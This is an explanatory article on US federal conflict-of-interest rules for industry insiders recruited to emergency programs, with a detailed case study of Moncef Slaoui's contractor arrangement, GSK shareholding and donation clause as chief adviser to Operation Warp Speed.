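# Conflicts of interest when industry insiders lead government emergency programs

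## What do US ethics rules require of people who enter government from industry?

In May 2020 the US government made Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive at GlaxoSmithKline, chief adviser of Operation Warp Speed, its program to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. He joined as a contractor and kept about $10 million of GlaxoSmithKline stock, although the company was a partner in one of the vaccine candidates. The advocates Holman and Jorge complained in *COVID-19 Vaccine Czar Moncef Slaoui Should Be Classified as a Special Government Employee* (2020) that his contract exempted him from the conflict-of-interest and disclosure rules that apply to other senior officials.

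Governments that need to act quickly often recruit industry insiders, meaning people who come from a company in the affected industry and still have a tie to it, such as shares, a job or a right to return. These people have a conflict of interest because their public work could affect their private interests, whether or not the conflict changes any decision.

Federal law treats corruption, the use of office for private gain, as a separate offence from a conflict of interest. Chapter 11 of the criminal code, the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), covers bribery, such as taking money to steer a contract, in section 201 and acts affecting a personal financial interest in section 208. A prosecutor has to prove a corrupt exchange for bribery but not for a section 208 violation, so an official who gave excellent advice can still have broken the law.

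Bias is a tendency to favor one side, and money is only one source of it. A person who has spent decades at one company may trust its methods and its people for reasons unrelated to its shares. Selling the shares ends the financial conflict but does not remove this bias.

Ethics rules mostly address officials' circumstances, such as what they own, rather than their motives, because outsiders can check an official's holdings far more easily than the reasons for a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* describes the federal rules as preventive, meant to stop officials from benefiting personally from their offices.

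### The criminal statute

The central rule, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for an executive-branch officer or employee to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest.

Under the statute, *personal and substantial participation* can take the form of a decision, approval, disapproval, recommendation, investigation or "the rendering of advice", so an adviser who never signs anything can violate the statute. Supervising a subordinate who does the work can count as personal participation. Participation is substantial if it has some significance for the matter, even if it doesn't determine the outcome.

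The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* on section 208 defines a *particular matter* as one that focuses on the interests of specific persons or of an identifiable class of them. A contract with one vaccine maker qualifies, and so does a safety rule for all vaccine makers. The Code calls the safety rule a matter of general applicability, meaning that it concerns a discrete class but no specific parties. A very broad decision, such as how much of the national budget should go to health, is not a particular matter.

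Section 208 covers the official's own financial interests and those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, any organization where the official serves as officer, director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about a future job. Someone on leave from a company is still its employee, so whatever the company stands to gain counts as theirs. Much the same applies to someone who has sold all their shares but has agreed to return to the company afterwards.

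The test of a *direct and predictable effect* comes not from the statute but from *Disqualifying financial interests*, section 2635.402 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the decision and the money, and predictable if the chance of it is real and not speculative. The dollar amount of the gain or loss is irrelevant. The size of the holding can matter, though, because the Office of Government Ethics, which writes these regulations, exempts small stakes in publicly traded companies. Its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the basic ceiling from $5,000 to $15,000.

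Section 216 of the same title sets the penalty at up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful violation. Prosecutions are rare; TRAC Reports, which compiles federal case records, shows two under section 208 in fiscal year 2026. The statute probably has most of its effect much earlier, when an agency's ethics lawyers review a newcomer's holdings and advise on what to do about them.

### Recusal, divestiture, waiver and disclosure

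Recusal means taking no part in the matter. *Remedies for Financial Conflicts of Interests*, guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, suggests that this is often enough for an official with one conflicting holding. Recusal works badly for the head of a program that has to choose among a handful of competing companies. A decision to fund one company can affect its rivals, so an official who is recused from one contract may have to be recused from the whole choice.

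Divestiture means selling or giving up the holding. According to the ethics office's *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, an agency can direct an employee to sell a holding that poses a "substantial conflict". Tax law lets some of those sellers defer capital gains tax.

An ethics waiver is written permission for an official to work on a matter despite the interest. Under the same guidance, agencies generally consider a waiver only where no exemption applies and neither recusal nor divestiture is reasonable. The official must first fully disclose the interest to the person responsible for their appointment. Under section 208(b)(1), that person must then determine in writing, before the official starts work on the matter, that the interest is not substantial enough to seem likely to compromise the integrity of the official's work.

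Under this test, an agency must sign a finding that the person's interest is not too substantial. The regulations let it consider the need for the person's services as one factor among several, but the statute does not let it waive a large conflict simply because the person is indispensable. Section 208(b)(3) allows a waiver when the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict, but only for special government employees who serve on federal advisory committees. A person running an emergency program would not normally qualify.

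The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consultation and notification regarding waivers* requires an agency to consult the Office of Government Ethics about a waiver when practicable and to send the office a copy. Members of the public can also get a copy on request, though the agency may withhold information exempt under freedom-of-information law.

These rules work only if someone knows what the official owns, so they depend on financial disclosure. Senior officials file public reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*, these cover assets, property, debts, income, positions held in organizations, and some information about past clients and employers. Journalists and rival companies can compare the reports with the official's decisions. Less senior employees whose duties could create conflicts, such as work on contracts, file confidential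 reports. Only the government sees those, so outsiders have to rely on the agency's reviewers to notice conflicts and deal with them.

### Three ways to bring someone in

Someone entering government from industry can be a regular employee, a special government employee or a contractor. Open Casebook's *Regulatory Design* notes that federal ethics regulation of individuals depends mainly on whether they are employees, so this status matters more than almost anything about the person's finances.

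A regular employee is subject to the full set of rules. Besides section 208, these include section 209 of Title 18, which forbids any outside party to pay or supplement the employee's government salary. Section 209 lets the employee stay in a former employer's pension, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan, but an interest in such a plan can still create a conflict under section 208.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for these offences, in section 202, describe special government employees as full-time or intermittent staff, paid or unpaid, whom the government takes on for at most 130 days in any period of 365 consecutive days. An adviser who works two days a week will stay under the limit, but someone who works every weekday reaches it in 26 weeks, and someone who works seven days a week, as people do in emergencies, reaches it in 19.

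Congress relaxed several rules for this group so that outside experts would not have to give up their careers for a few months of service. Section 209 does not apply to them, so they may keep drawing a company salary. They also face narrower limits on representing others before the government for pay. Section 208 still applies to them in full.

Section 208 can make it a crime for a federal employee to advise on a contract for a company they own shares in. It does not apply to contractors, because they are not federal employees. Contractors in official roles can still be prosecuted for taking bribes, because section 201, the bribery law, extends to people who act on the government's behalf.

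| Duty | Regular employee | Special government employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of matters that affect one's own finances (section 208) | Yes | Yes | No; procurement rules impose a similar duty for some staff |
| Financial disclosure | Public report for senior officials; confidential report for many others | Usually confidential; public for senior posts expected to last more than 60 days in a year | No report under the ethics statutes; some staff disclose to their own employer |
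| No outside salary for the government work (section 209) | Yes | No | No |
| No paid representation of others before the government (section 203) | Yes, broadly | Only in specific-party matters they worked on, or that are pending in their agency once they have served there more than 60 days in the past year | No |
| Who can permit work despite a conflict | Appointing official, in writing | Appointing official, in writing; a balancing test for advisory committees | For some staff, the head of the contracting office |
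| Can make policy and award contracts | Yes, if the post carries the authority | Yes, if the post carries the authority | No |

### What the procurement rules add

If the criminal statute doesn't cover contractors, an agency might be tempted to hire everyone as a contractor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook for buying goods and services, is supposed to prevent this by limiting how contractors work and what they do.

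One limit concerns supervision. The FAR's *Personal services contracts* rule forbids agencies to award a contract that creates, in effect, an employer-employee relationship, unless a statute authorizes it. The key question is whether the government will exercise "relatively continuous supervision and control" over the contractor's people. Six indicators help to answer it:

- work on the government's site
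- tools and equipment that the government supplies
- services that go directly into the agency's own mission
- civil servants who do comparable work in the same or similar agencies
- a need likely to last beyond a year
- work that by its nature requires government direction

Ordering a report and rejecting a bad one does not count as supervision of this kind.

The best-known statutory authorization is section 3109 of Title 5, which covers temporary experts and consultants, but people hired under it are often still subject to the ethics rules. Holman and Jorge, in *Second Request, Employment Status of Moncef Slaoui*, quote the government's personnel office as treating experts appointed under that section as federal civil service employees. Section 208 therefore applies to them.

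The FAR's *Inherently Governmental Functions* rule also says agencies may not use contracts for work that only officials should do. This work includes determining agency policy, directing federal employees, deciding what the government will buy, and awarding contracts. According to an executive-branch policy quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*, the reason is that government action should result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials".

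Contractors may still do a great deal just short of that line, including analyzing policy options, helping to plan purchases, drafting statements of work and giving technical evaluations of bids. A contractor may not vote on the board that selects the winning bidder but may serve as its technical adviser. The official formally makes the decision, but this makes little practical difference if the official lacks the expertise to disagree with the adviser, and agencies are most likely to be short of expertise in an emergency. The rule also does not cover personal services contracts that a statute authorizes, so an agency with that authority has more freedom in how it uses contractors.

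The FAR has a conflict rule for individual contractor staff, in a subpart titled *Preventing Personal Conflicts of Interest for Contractor Employees Performing Acquisition Functions*. A 2011 rule in the Federal Register created it after Congress ordered a policy on the subject. Covered staff must disclose their financial interests to their employer, and the employer must keep them off any task where it cannot prevent or mitigate the conflict. In exceptional circumstances, the head of the contracting office may approve a mitigation plan or a waiver after finding in writing that this is in the government's best interest. This standard is much looser than the one in section 208.

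The FAR subpart covers only contractor staff who support or advise on acquisition, meaning the planning, evaluation, award and management of government contracts, and only under contracts above the threshold for simplified purchasing. It does not cover a contractor who advises on scientific strategy or regulation. It also does not cover a self-employed person who contracts directly with the government and does all of the acquisition work alone, because the FAR requires contracting officers to leave the conflict clause out of such contracts. This is apparently because the clause relies on an employer to do the screening, and a self-employed person has none. Three procurement agencies proposed changes to the subpart in the Federal Register (2014), in response to a law that called for a review of whether the rules should cover more contractor staff, but the current text still covers only acquisition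 work.

The FAR is being rewritten, and agencies already apply the new text through formal deviations from the codified version. The Department of Defense has used the new Part 37, *Service Contracting*, since February 1, 2026, and the government proposed formal rules to implement the wider overhaul in June 2026. The new text keeps the bar on personal services contracts. It also directs agencies not to use advisory contracts for policy-making, decision-making or managerial work, and to make contractors identify themselves in meetings where their status might be unclear. The rewritten subpart on contractor employees' personal conflicts of interest is almost unchanged and still exempts the self-employed.

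### The same $1 million in each status

Suppose an expert owns $1 million of stock in a publicly traded company, and an agency asks the expert for advice on whether to give that company a contract.

If the expert is a regular employee, section 208 applies, because giving advice counts as participation, a contract counts as a particular matter, and the holding is far above $15,000. If the company is worth $80 billion, a $1 million stake is one part in 80,000, and a contract that earns the company $100 million in profit is worth about $1,250 to the expert. The prohibition still applies, although such a small gain would help an argument for a waiver. If the company is worth $2 billion and the award would raise its value by half, the expert stands to gain $500,000, and it is hard to see how an agency could call that insubstantial. Without a waiver, the expert must either sell the holding or take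 no part in the contract decision.

The result is the same if the expert is a special government employee. The disclosure report is more likely to be confidential, and the rules on outside salary are looser, but neither difference removes the conflict created by the shares. The balancing test would be available only if the expert gave the advice as a member of a federal advisory committee.

For contractors, the rules depend on details that have little to do with the risk. An expert employed by a consulting firm with a large enough contract to support the agency's purchasing must disclose the shares to the firm. The firm must then take the expert off the task unless it can resolve the conflict in consultation with the agency or get a mitigation plan or waiver. A self-employed expert who contracts directly with the agency and does all the work alone can keep the whole $1 million in shares and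 advise on the contract without breaking section 208 or triggering the FAR's staff-conflict clause. The expert still may not award the contract or vote on the selection board. Any duty to disclose the shares, sell them or stay out of the matter would have to come from other contracting rules or from terms the agency negotiated.

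## On what terms did Moncef Slaoui lead Operation Warp Speed?

Slaoui worked at GlaxoSmithKline for about 30 years and ran its pharmaceutical research and then its vaccine research. ProPublica credits him with leading the development of vaccines against cervical cancer, malaria and shingles. He also handled acquisitions. In a letter, eleven senators pointed to the company's purchases of Sirtris Pharmaceuticals for $720 million in 2008 and Human Genome Sciences for over $3 billion in 2012 (Office of Senator Baldwin, 2020).

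When he retired from the company in 2017, he held nearly 500,000 of its shares, according to corporate filings cited in KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed’s Quest to Defeat COVID*. He became a partner at Medicxi, a venture capital firm whose investors included GlaxoSmithKline and a division of Johnson & Johnson. He also chaired Galvani Bioelectronics, which GlaxoSmithKline controls, and sat on the boards of several biotechnology companies. These included Moderna, where he chaired the product development committee, and Lonza, a Swiss manufacturer that agreed in May 2020 to make Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine.

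On May 15, 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced Slaoui as chief adviser of Operation Warp Speed and General Gustave Perna as its chief operating officer. According to the announcement, quoted in KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine*, the program aimed to have substantial quantities of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021.

### The Moderna options

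Slaoui's stake in Moderna drew attention first. The government had awarded the company $483 million for its vaccine on April 16. Thirteen days later, Moderna gave Slaoui options to buy 18,270 shares, on top of the 137,168 options he had received since 2018. He told KFF Health News that he was not discussing a government role at the time, and that HHS Secretary Alex Azar first offered him the job on May 6. HHS declined to confirm this timeline. Slaoui lost the April options when he left Moderna's board.

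Many reports overstated what he could have made from his stake by valuing it at about $12.4 million. That figure is the market value of all 155,438 shares at $80 each, but an option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so the holder gains only the difference between that price and the market price. The April options, for example, had a fixed price of $46.37, so each was worth $33.63 when the shares traded at $80.

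KFF Health News allowed for this, left out the April options, and estimated the rest at roughly $7 million on May 14, $9.1 million on May 18 and $8 million on May 20. Kim and Faulders (2020), in *Coronavirus vaccine czar to divest some holdings amid conflict concerns*, put the likely proceeds lower, at just over $5.5 million on May 18, because Slaoui could sell only about half his holding and would probably forfeit the rest.

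The jump on May 18 followed Moderna's announcement of promising early trial results. Slaoui had said at the White House on May 15 that he had just seen early data from a coronavirus vaccine trial. According to Accountable.US's *Trump’s New “Vaccine Czar” Stands to Receive Up To $450K Tax Break*, he then tweeted that there was no conflict of interest "and there never has been" and later deleted the tweet. On May 18, HHS said that he had resigned from Moderna's board, was selling his holdings, and would donate any gain in their value since the evening of May 14 to cancer research.

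Fierce Pharma reported an estimate of $2.4 million for this donation, assuming he sold all of his roughly 155,000 shares at the May 18 price. By KFF Health News's figures, the gain between May 14 and May 20 was about $1 million, and it would be smaller if he forfeited half the options. The promise meant he would not profit from the announcement of his appointment or from the trial results, but he kept the earlier gains, including those after the federal award in April.

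HHS said Slaoui sold on May 20 but declined to provide documents. Directors normally have to report such sales to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Slaoui had left the board five days earlier and no longer had to.

### The GlaxoSmithKline shares

Slaoui refused to sell his GlaxoSmithKline shares, worth about $10 million. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2020) quotes him as saying, "I cannot take the job if I have to sell them." He called the shares his retirement, and in an October 2020 interview he said he wanted the steady income from their dividends. He agreed in the same interview that there could be a conflict of interest and that someone should investigate it. Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal (2020), Democratic members of Congress writing with their colleague Katie Porter, quoted the interview in a letter to him and called his dependence on the dividends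 a "textbook case" of a conflict of interest.

A federal employee with Slaoui's shares in GlaxoSmithKline, which was developing one of the candidate vaccines with Sanofi, would have had to sell them, get a waiver, or stay out of any choice among the candidates. HHS avoided these requirements by hiring Slaoui as a contractor, though critics disputed whether someone in his role could be classed as one.

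Sarah Arbes, an assistant secretary at HHS, defended the arrangement to the subcommittee in September, writing that it was "virtually impossible" to find qualified people with no financial interest in companies making vaccines or other medical products. Virginia Canter, an ethics lawyer at a watchdog group, told Kim and Faulders that the government should have looked in universities, hospitals and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

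Canter may have underestimated how few people outside industry had taken several vaccines through development and large-scale production. But that shortage explains only why HHS wanted someone with Slaoui's experience, which he would still have had after selling his shares. HHS needed a special arrangement because he made keeping them a condition of taking the job.

### The contract

HHS hired Slaoui through Advanced Decision Vectors, a consulting firm in Alexandria, Virginia, that had an NIH contract. ProPublica's *Advanced Decision Vectors LLC* lists a first commitment of $100,000 on May 15, the day of the announcement, and a total of about $3.75 million by June 2021. This money covered several consultants and other support work.

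Slaoui's part of the contract took effect on May 18. HHS and the press had said he would work for $1, but NPR's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges* reported a fee of $1,000, plus food, lodging and economy-class travel. HHS said he never intended to bill for the $1,000 and would give it to NIH if the law required the firm to pay him. Senator Elizabeth Warren told NPR that the low pay showed how much he valued keeping his investments. The pay is weak evidence of that, since a wealthy retired executive might well have worked for almost nothing anyway.

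Federal spending records describe Slaoui's scope of work as expert advice on developing and mass-producing vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, and on coordinating several health agencies. HHS said he would not make decisions about licensing products or awarding grants or federal contracts. A board that included the secretaries of HHS and Defense approved the program's investments each week. Slaoui told an interviewer that he was not a decision-maker but had "significant influence".

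Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told NPR that the agreement had the usual protections for consultants and that this route was probably quicker than the ethics process for employees. HHS also added conflict-of-interest terms for the firm's advisers. They appear in HHS's *Financial Holdings and Non-Disclosure Statement* (2020) for Carlo de Notaristefani, another of the advisers, and the subcommittee quotes the same donation terms from Slaoui's statement. The main requirements were:

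- to leave, within 48 hours of being hired, the boards of companies involved in Operation Warp Speed
- to join no other boards while working under the contract
- to list shares in companies whose COVID-19 products were part of the program, and donate some of the gains on them
- to buy no more drug-company securities, apart from ordinary stock dividends and pay for service on permitted boards

Advanced Decision Vectors, rather than HHS, decided which boards an adviser had to leave. The donation terms did not cover stock options or restricted shares. Jacob Frenkel, a former Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer, told KFF Health News that the agreement was "poorly drafted" and could have barred advisers from exercising options while they worked for the government.

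The contract papers list board seats at Moderna, Lonza, Artizan, Clasado and ViceBio, and an advisory role at Brii Biosciences. HHS told NPR that Slaoui had left every board "with even the appearance of conflict". But Warren and colleagues wrote in October that he reportedly still held leadership positions at Medicxi, Galvani and the vaccine developer SutroVax. At least some of these ties lasted or resumed. In March 2021, BioCentury's *Slaoui stepping back from all biopharma roles* (2021) described him as a Medicxi partner, and GlaxoSmithKline dismissed him as chairman of Galvani that month.

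A separate dispute concerned Lonza. HHS had said that Slaoui held no other stock in companies working on COVID-19 products. In September, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2020) released his May 16 statement, which listed securities in Lonza as well as in Moderna and GlaxoSmithKline. HHS replied that he had left Lonza's board before he received any equity, but ProPublica reported that he had kept Lonza shares of unknown value. He may have listed share-based board pay that Lonza had promised but not yet delivered, which would fit both his statement and HHS's reply.

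### The donation clause

Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal (2020), writing to HHS in August, quoted its July 30 description of the arrangement, under which Slaoui would donate "any increase" in the value of his holdings. By mid-August an HHS official was describing something narrower. According to Law360's *House Panel Seeks Answers On Virus Vaccine Campaign*, the official referred to shares that gained more than the average pharmaceutical index. The contract contains this narrower version, which works as follows:

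1. When the adviser signs, HHS takes the price of the Fidelity Select Pharmaceuticals Portfolio, a mutual fund that invests in drug companies, as its index. It removes any company whose shares the adviser has listed if that company makes up more than 5% of the fund.
2. On the adviser's last day, HHS compares the value of the listed shares with what they would have been worth if they had grown at the same rate as the fund. It also deducts ordinary stock dividends.
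3. The adviser donates the excess to NIH, either while alive or by will. A donation by will "may occur on the last death of the employee and his or her spouse".

This is the sensible reading of the second step, and HHS and NPR used it, but the wording is faulty. Taken literally, the formula subtracts the index's gain from the final value of the shares without also subtracting their starting value. An adviser whose $10 million holding grew to $13 million would then owe more than $10 million, which nobody can have intended.

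Suppose a $10 million holding rises 30%, to $13 million. If the index rises 20%, the holding would have reached $12 million at the index's rate, so the adviser owes $1 million and keeps the other $2 million of the gain. If the index rises 35%, the holding would have reached $13.5 million at that rate, so the adviser owes nothing and keeps the full $3 million. Under a promise to donate any increase, the adviser would owe $3 million in both cases.

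Delay reduces the cost of the donation further, because the clause adds no interest. Slaoui was 61 in September 2020 and his wife was 50, so a wait of 30 years was quite possible. At a discount rate of 4% a year, $1 million paid in 30 years costs about $308,000 in today's money, and at 7% about $131,000.

| Change in shares | Change in index | Gain or loss on $10 million | Donation of "any increase" | Donation under the contract | Present cost if paid in 30 years, at 4% |
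|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | +20% | +$3 million | $3 million | $1 million | $308,000 |
| +30% | +35% | +$3 million | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| −10% | 0% | −$1 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

GlaxoSmithKline was so large that a single vaccine contract would probably have moved its share price much less than the round numbers in the table. The table still shows which incentives the clause changes.

If Slaoui donated the money as soon as he left, he would give up every dollar above the index. The clause would then address the most obvious worry by removing his financial reason to favor GlaxoSmithKline, his old company, over its rivals during his service. If he waited 30 years, though, each of those dollars would cost him only about 31 cents in today's money, and he would keep most of the incentive.

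The clause does not require Slaoui to donate gains on his GlaxoSmithKline stock that match gains in other drug stocks. Federal spending on vaccines and treatments could lift the whole drug industry, and the index with it. If Warp Speed raised all drug stocks by 10%, he would gain $1 million and donate none of it. HHS had a good reason to subtract general market movements, since Slaoui did not cause them, but an index of the whole stock market would have better fitted its stated aim of capturing gains "attributable to the government's efforts to combat COVID-19".

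Slaoui still bore any losses on his GlaxoSmithKline shares, which gave him a reason to protect the company. If he advised the government to drop the company's vaccine and the shares fell 10%, he would lose $1 million. He also kept the cash dividends, which would come to $500,000 a year at a yield of 5%. Warren and colleagues argued that he might, even unconsciously, avoid decisions that threatened those payments.

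The calculation also stops on the adviser's last day, although a vaccine contract can affect a company's profits for years. Warren and colleagues pointed out in their August letter that Slaoui would keep any later gains on the shares, even those that resulted from his own decisions.

The clause may have required no donation. ProPublica reported in the fall of 2020 that both GlaxoSmithKline's shares and the index had fallen since Slaoui joined. The formula refers only to a "percentage increase" in the index, so it is unclear what an adviser would owe if the shares fell by less than the index did.

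### The other three advisers

Advanced Decision Vectors also supplied de Notaristefani, who oversaw manufacturing, and William Erhardt and Rachel Harrigan, who worked on treatments. All three had worked for large drug companies and still held shares in them. Their statements, dated May 28, applied the donation clause to only some of their holdings. Advisers could keep everything they earned on holdings that HHS had determined were not involved in COVID-19 products or were "otherwise not related" to the adviser's work.

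De Notaristefani had been an executive vice president at Teva, a maker of generic drugs, and owned 665,799 of its shares in March 2020. According to corporate filings, he was due to stay at Teva until the end of June to help with the transition, but he was working for Warp Speed by May. HHS put his Teva shares in the exempt group. Teva received no Warp Speed money. However, it made hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a COVID-19 treatment, and had donated millions of tablets to US hospitals.

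Erhardt left Pfizer in May 2020, and Harrigan had left it in 2010. Both held Pfizer shares of unknown value. Pfizer had been developing a vaccine since at least March, and in July the government ordered 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. Erhardt also held shares in three other companies:

- Thermo Fisher Scientific, which had received millions of federal dollars for coronavirus testing materials
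- PhaseBio, which was testing a drug in COVID-19 patients
- Incyte, which was studying one of its existing drugs as a treatment

The subcommittee concluded that HHS's certifications "appear to be inaccurate". It quoted only the part about companies not being involved in COVID-19 products, which was plainly wrong about Pfizer. HHS could have defended the Pfizer holdings under the other part, because Erhardt and Harrigan advised on treatments and Pfizer's contract was for a vaccine. That defense is much weaker for Erhardt's shares in PhaseBio and Incyte, which were both testing treatments. HHS declined to discuss the certifications with ProPublica.

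### How the terms became public

The full contract took more than five months to come out. The Moderna options became public almost at once because Slaoui, as a director, had reported them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The *New York Times* reported the GlaxoSmithKline stake on May 20. Two days later, the eleven senators asked the White House for his ethics documents and urged it to make him sell his drug-industry holdings.

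Warren, Blumenthal and Jayapal wrote to HHS on June 15. In July the department's inspector general let Slaoui keep his investments, according to a *Washington Post* report summarized in KFF Health News' *Drug Investments Under Fire Over Possible Conflicts Of Interest*. HHS answered the lawmakers on July 30, naming Advanced Decision Vectors and describing the donation, but it refused to give them the contract. Senator Warren's office released that answer on August 25 in *Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal Obtain and Release Troubling New Information* (2020).

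Meanwhile, the House subcommittee chaired by James Clyburn had asked Slaoui and the firm for documents. On September 2 the firm handed over four documents totaling 18 pages. Six days later its lawyer, citing nondisclosure agreements, said it would provide nothing more without a subpoena. The pages already provided revealed the "last death" provision, the Lonza entry and the other advisers' holdings. Clyburn made the documents public in late September and threatened a subpoena.

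At a Senate hearing on September 23, Warren asked four senior federal health officials, including Anthony Fauci and Stephen Hahn, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, whether they owned stock in companies developing COVID-19 vaccines. All four said no, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *At HELP Hearing, Warren Draws Attention to Vaccine Czar Conflicts of Interest* (2020). Hahn said his agency took no part in Warp Speed's decisions and he could not comment on Slaoui's finances.

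HHS finally gave the contract to NPR at the end of October, after NPR asked about new letters from members of Congress. Slaoui told NPR that he agreed on the need for transparency and would answer the lawmakers' questions. A White House spokesman called the letters "politically motivated attacks". The department's online list of released Warp Speed contracts, last reviewed in February 2026, includes GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine contract but not the one with Advanced Decision Vectors.

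Had Slaoui been a senior federal employee, his public disclosure report would have shown his holdings without any help from Congress.

### What happened to the shares and the donations

Slaoui stepped down in early 2021, according to Citeline's *Moncef Slaoui Fired From GSK Role After Sexual Harassment Inquiry*. HHS should have calculated the GlaxoSmithKline donation then, but there appears to be no public record of the result, or any record that he made either the donation to NIH or the one to cancer research.

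This is only weak evidence that he did not pay, because private donations often leave no public trace. He may have owed NIH nothing, and the contract lets anything he did owe be paid after he and his wife have died. The Moderna promise had no such provision for delay, but the HHS statement named no recipient or deadline, so outsiders could not easily check whether he kept it.

It is also unclear whether he still owns the GlaxoSmithKline shares. In March 2021 the company dismissed him as chairman of Galvani after an investigation substantiated allegations that he had sexually harassed an employee several years earlier (Paton and Griffin, 2021, *GlaxoSmithKline gets rid of Trump’s vaccine adviser Slaoui for sexual harassment*). In December 2021 he agreed to repay $3.86 million of past stock awards, according to the company's annual report, quoted in Endpoints News' *Former Warp Speed chief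 agrees to pay GSK back $3.9M*. The repayment was to the company rather than NIH, and arose from the harassment case, not his government work. FDAnews' *Moncef Slaoui to Return About $3.9 Million in Cash to GSK* (2022) reported that he would pay in cash, so the repayment doesn't show whether he had kept his shares.

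## Should Slaoui have been a government employee?

Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and Lower Drug Prices Now, filed the first formal complaint about Slaoui's status on May 28, 2020, ten days after his contract took effect. In Public Citizen's *Special Government Employee Status of Moncef Slaoui, Operation Warp Speed* (2020), they asked the HHS inspector general and the Office of Government Ethics to decide whether he was legally a special government employee, and suggested he might be a regular one. In either role, his GlaxoSmithKline shares would have been covered by section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute.

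### The three-part test

The conflict-of-interest laws do not define "employee". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions that agencies generally follow, takes the definition from Title 5, the part of the U.S. Code on government personnel. It confirmed this approach in 2002. Title 5 defines employees as people who are appointed in the civil service by a federal official, perform a federal function, and are supervised by a federal official.

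Slaoui clearly performed a federal function, since he advised on which vaccines the government should pay for and how to make them in bulk.

Whether Slaoui was supervised is a little harder to judge. The complainants argued that he answered to higher officials, including the President. In his October 2020 interview, quoted by Warren and colleagues, Slaoui said that before taking the job he had insisted on being "empowered with no interference". That suggests he had no supervisor, but many senior officials work with little day-to-day direction and are still employees. Azar, the HHS secretary, could presumably have given Slaoui instructions or ended the arrangement.

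The main difficulty with classifying Slaoui as an employee is that HHS never formally appointed him to a civil service post. He worked under an agreement with a private firm. The Office of Legal Counsel has treated a missing appointment as important. Its 2005 opinion *Whether Conflict of Interest Laws Apply to a Person*, about a Mr. Thompson who was going to assist a Supreme Court nominee, begins its analysis with the fact that no federal official would appoint Thompson in the civil service. If the law always requires a formal appointment, HHS is right that Slaoui was not an employee.

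The complainants relied on the Office of Legal Counsel's *Conflict of Interest* (1977), an opinion about an unnamed "Mr. A" who advised the President almost daily. The office concluded that these informal talks did not make him an employee. But Mr. A had also begun to organize and chair meetings of officials on a social issue and to coordinate the government's work on it, and the office concluded that the government should designate him a special government employee for that work. It also accepted that someone might count as an employee without a formal appointment if both sides had a "firm mutual understanding" that a relatively formal relationship existed, or if they had skipped the appointment to avoid the conflict-of-interest laws.

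Slaoui's position was more formal than Mr. A's. By his own account, Azar offered him the job on May 6, more than a week before the government gave Advanced Decision Vectors the contract to employ him. HHS then announced his title and put him alongside General Perna at the head of the program. There is decent evidence that HHS avoided appointing him because of the ethics laws, since Slaoui had made keeping his shares a condition of taking the job.

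HHS could reply that agencies routinely hire consultants through firms and that it needed someone quickly. The 1977 opinion is also an imperfect precedent, because the adviser it dealt with had no consulting firm between him and the government. The complainants probably had the better argument overall, but a reasonable government lawyer could have disagreed with them about whether Slaoui had been appointed.

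### Adviser or decision-maker?

HHS defended the arrangement mostly by describing Slaoui's role. It said in its July 30 reply, quoted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2020), that he advised the program's federal leaders on science and medicine under a contract that barred inherently governmental functions. A spokesperson later told NPR that his expertise was "invaluable" to the program's board but that he did not commit the government to any spending. The board, which included the two department secretaries and members of the White House coronavirus task force, made the final decisions on investments.

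This is a reasonable answer to the procurement rules, which let contractors advise but not decide. It does not answer section 208, which covers advice as well as decisions, as Warren and colleagues pointed out in August. Whether section 208 applied to Slaoui therefore depended on whether he was an employee, regardless of whether he advised or made decisions.

HHS also told Law360 that career ethics officers had determined that his "contractor status, divestiture and board resignations" complied with the department's standards. That wording suggests the officers took his contractor status as given. They may well have been right about the rules for contractors without asking whether he should have been one, and HHS published no analysis of that question.

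In letters to Slaoui and Advanced Decision Vectors on August 12, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis wrote that the administration had not explained how the arrangement fit within the limits that procurement rules place on contractors.

Warren and her colleagues went further and called it "simply impossible" to be the program's chief adviser without performing inherently governmental functions. They cited a 1998 law, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act, which defines these functions to include binding the United States by contract or policy. But the law normally excludes advice and recommendations to federal officials.

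Both sides could cite Slaoui's interview. He called himself an influential adviser rather than a decision-maker, but he agreed with the interviewer that he could persuade people to direct money in ways that might benefit him. He also said of the program's scientific choices, "We make that decision." Warren and colleagues argued that this contradicted HHS's account.

In context the remark is less damning. Slaoui was describing a group of scientists who discussed the options and came to a common view, and he denied that he made choices alone and told others to carry them out. That fits HHS's description of a team that made recommendations to a board. How often the board changed or rejected those recommendations matters more, but HHS did not publish that information. If the board approved nearly everything, the team was making the real decisions, and Slaoui was its most senior scientist.

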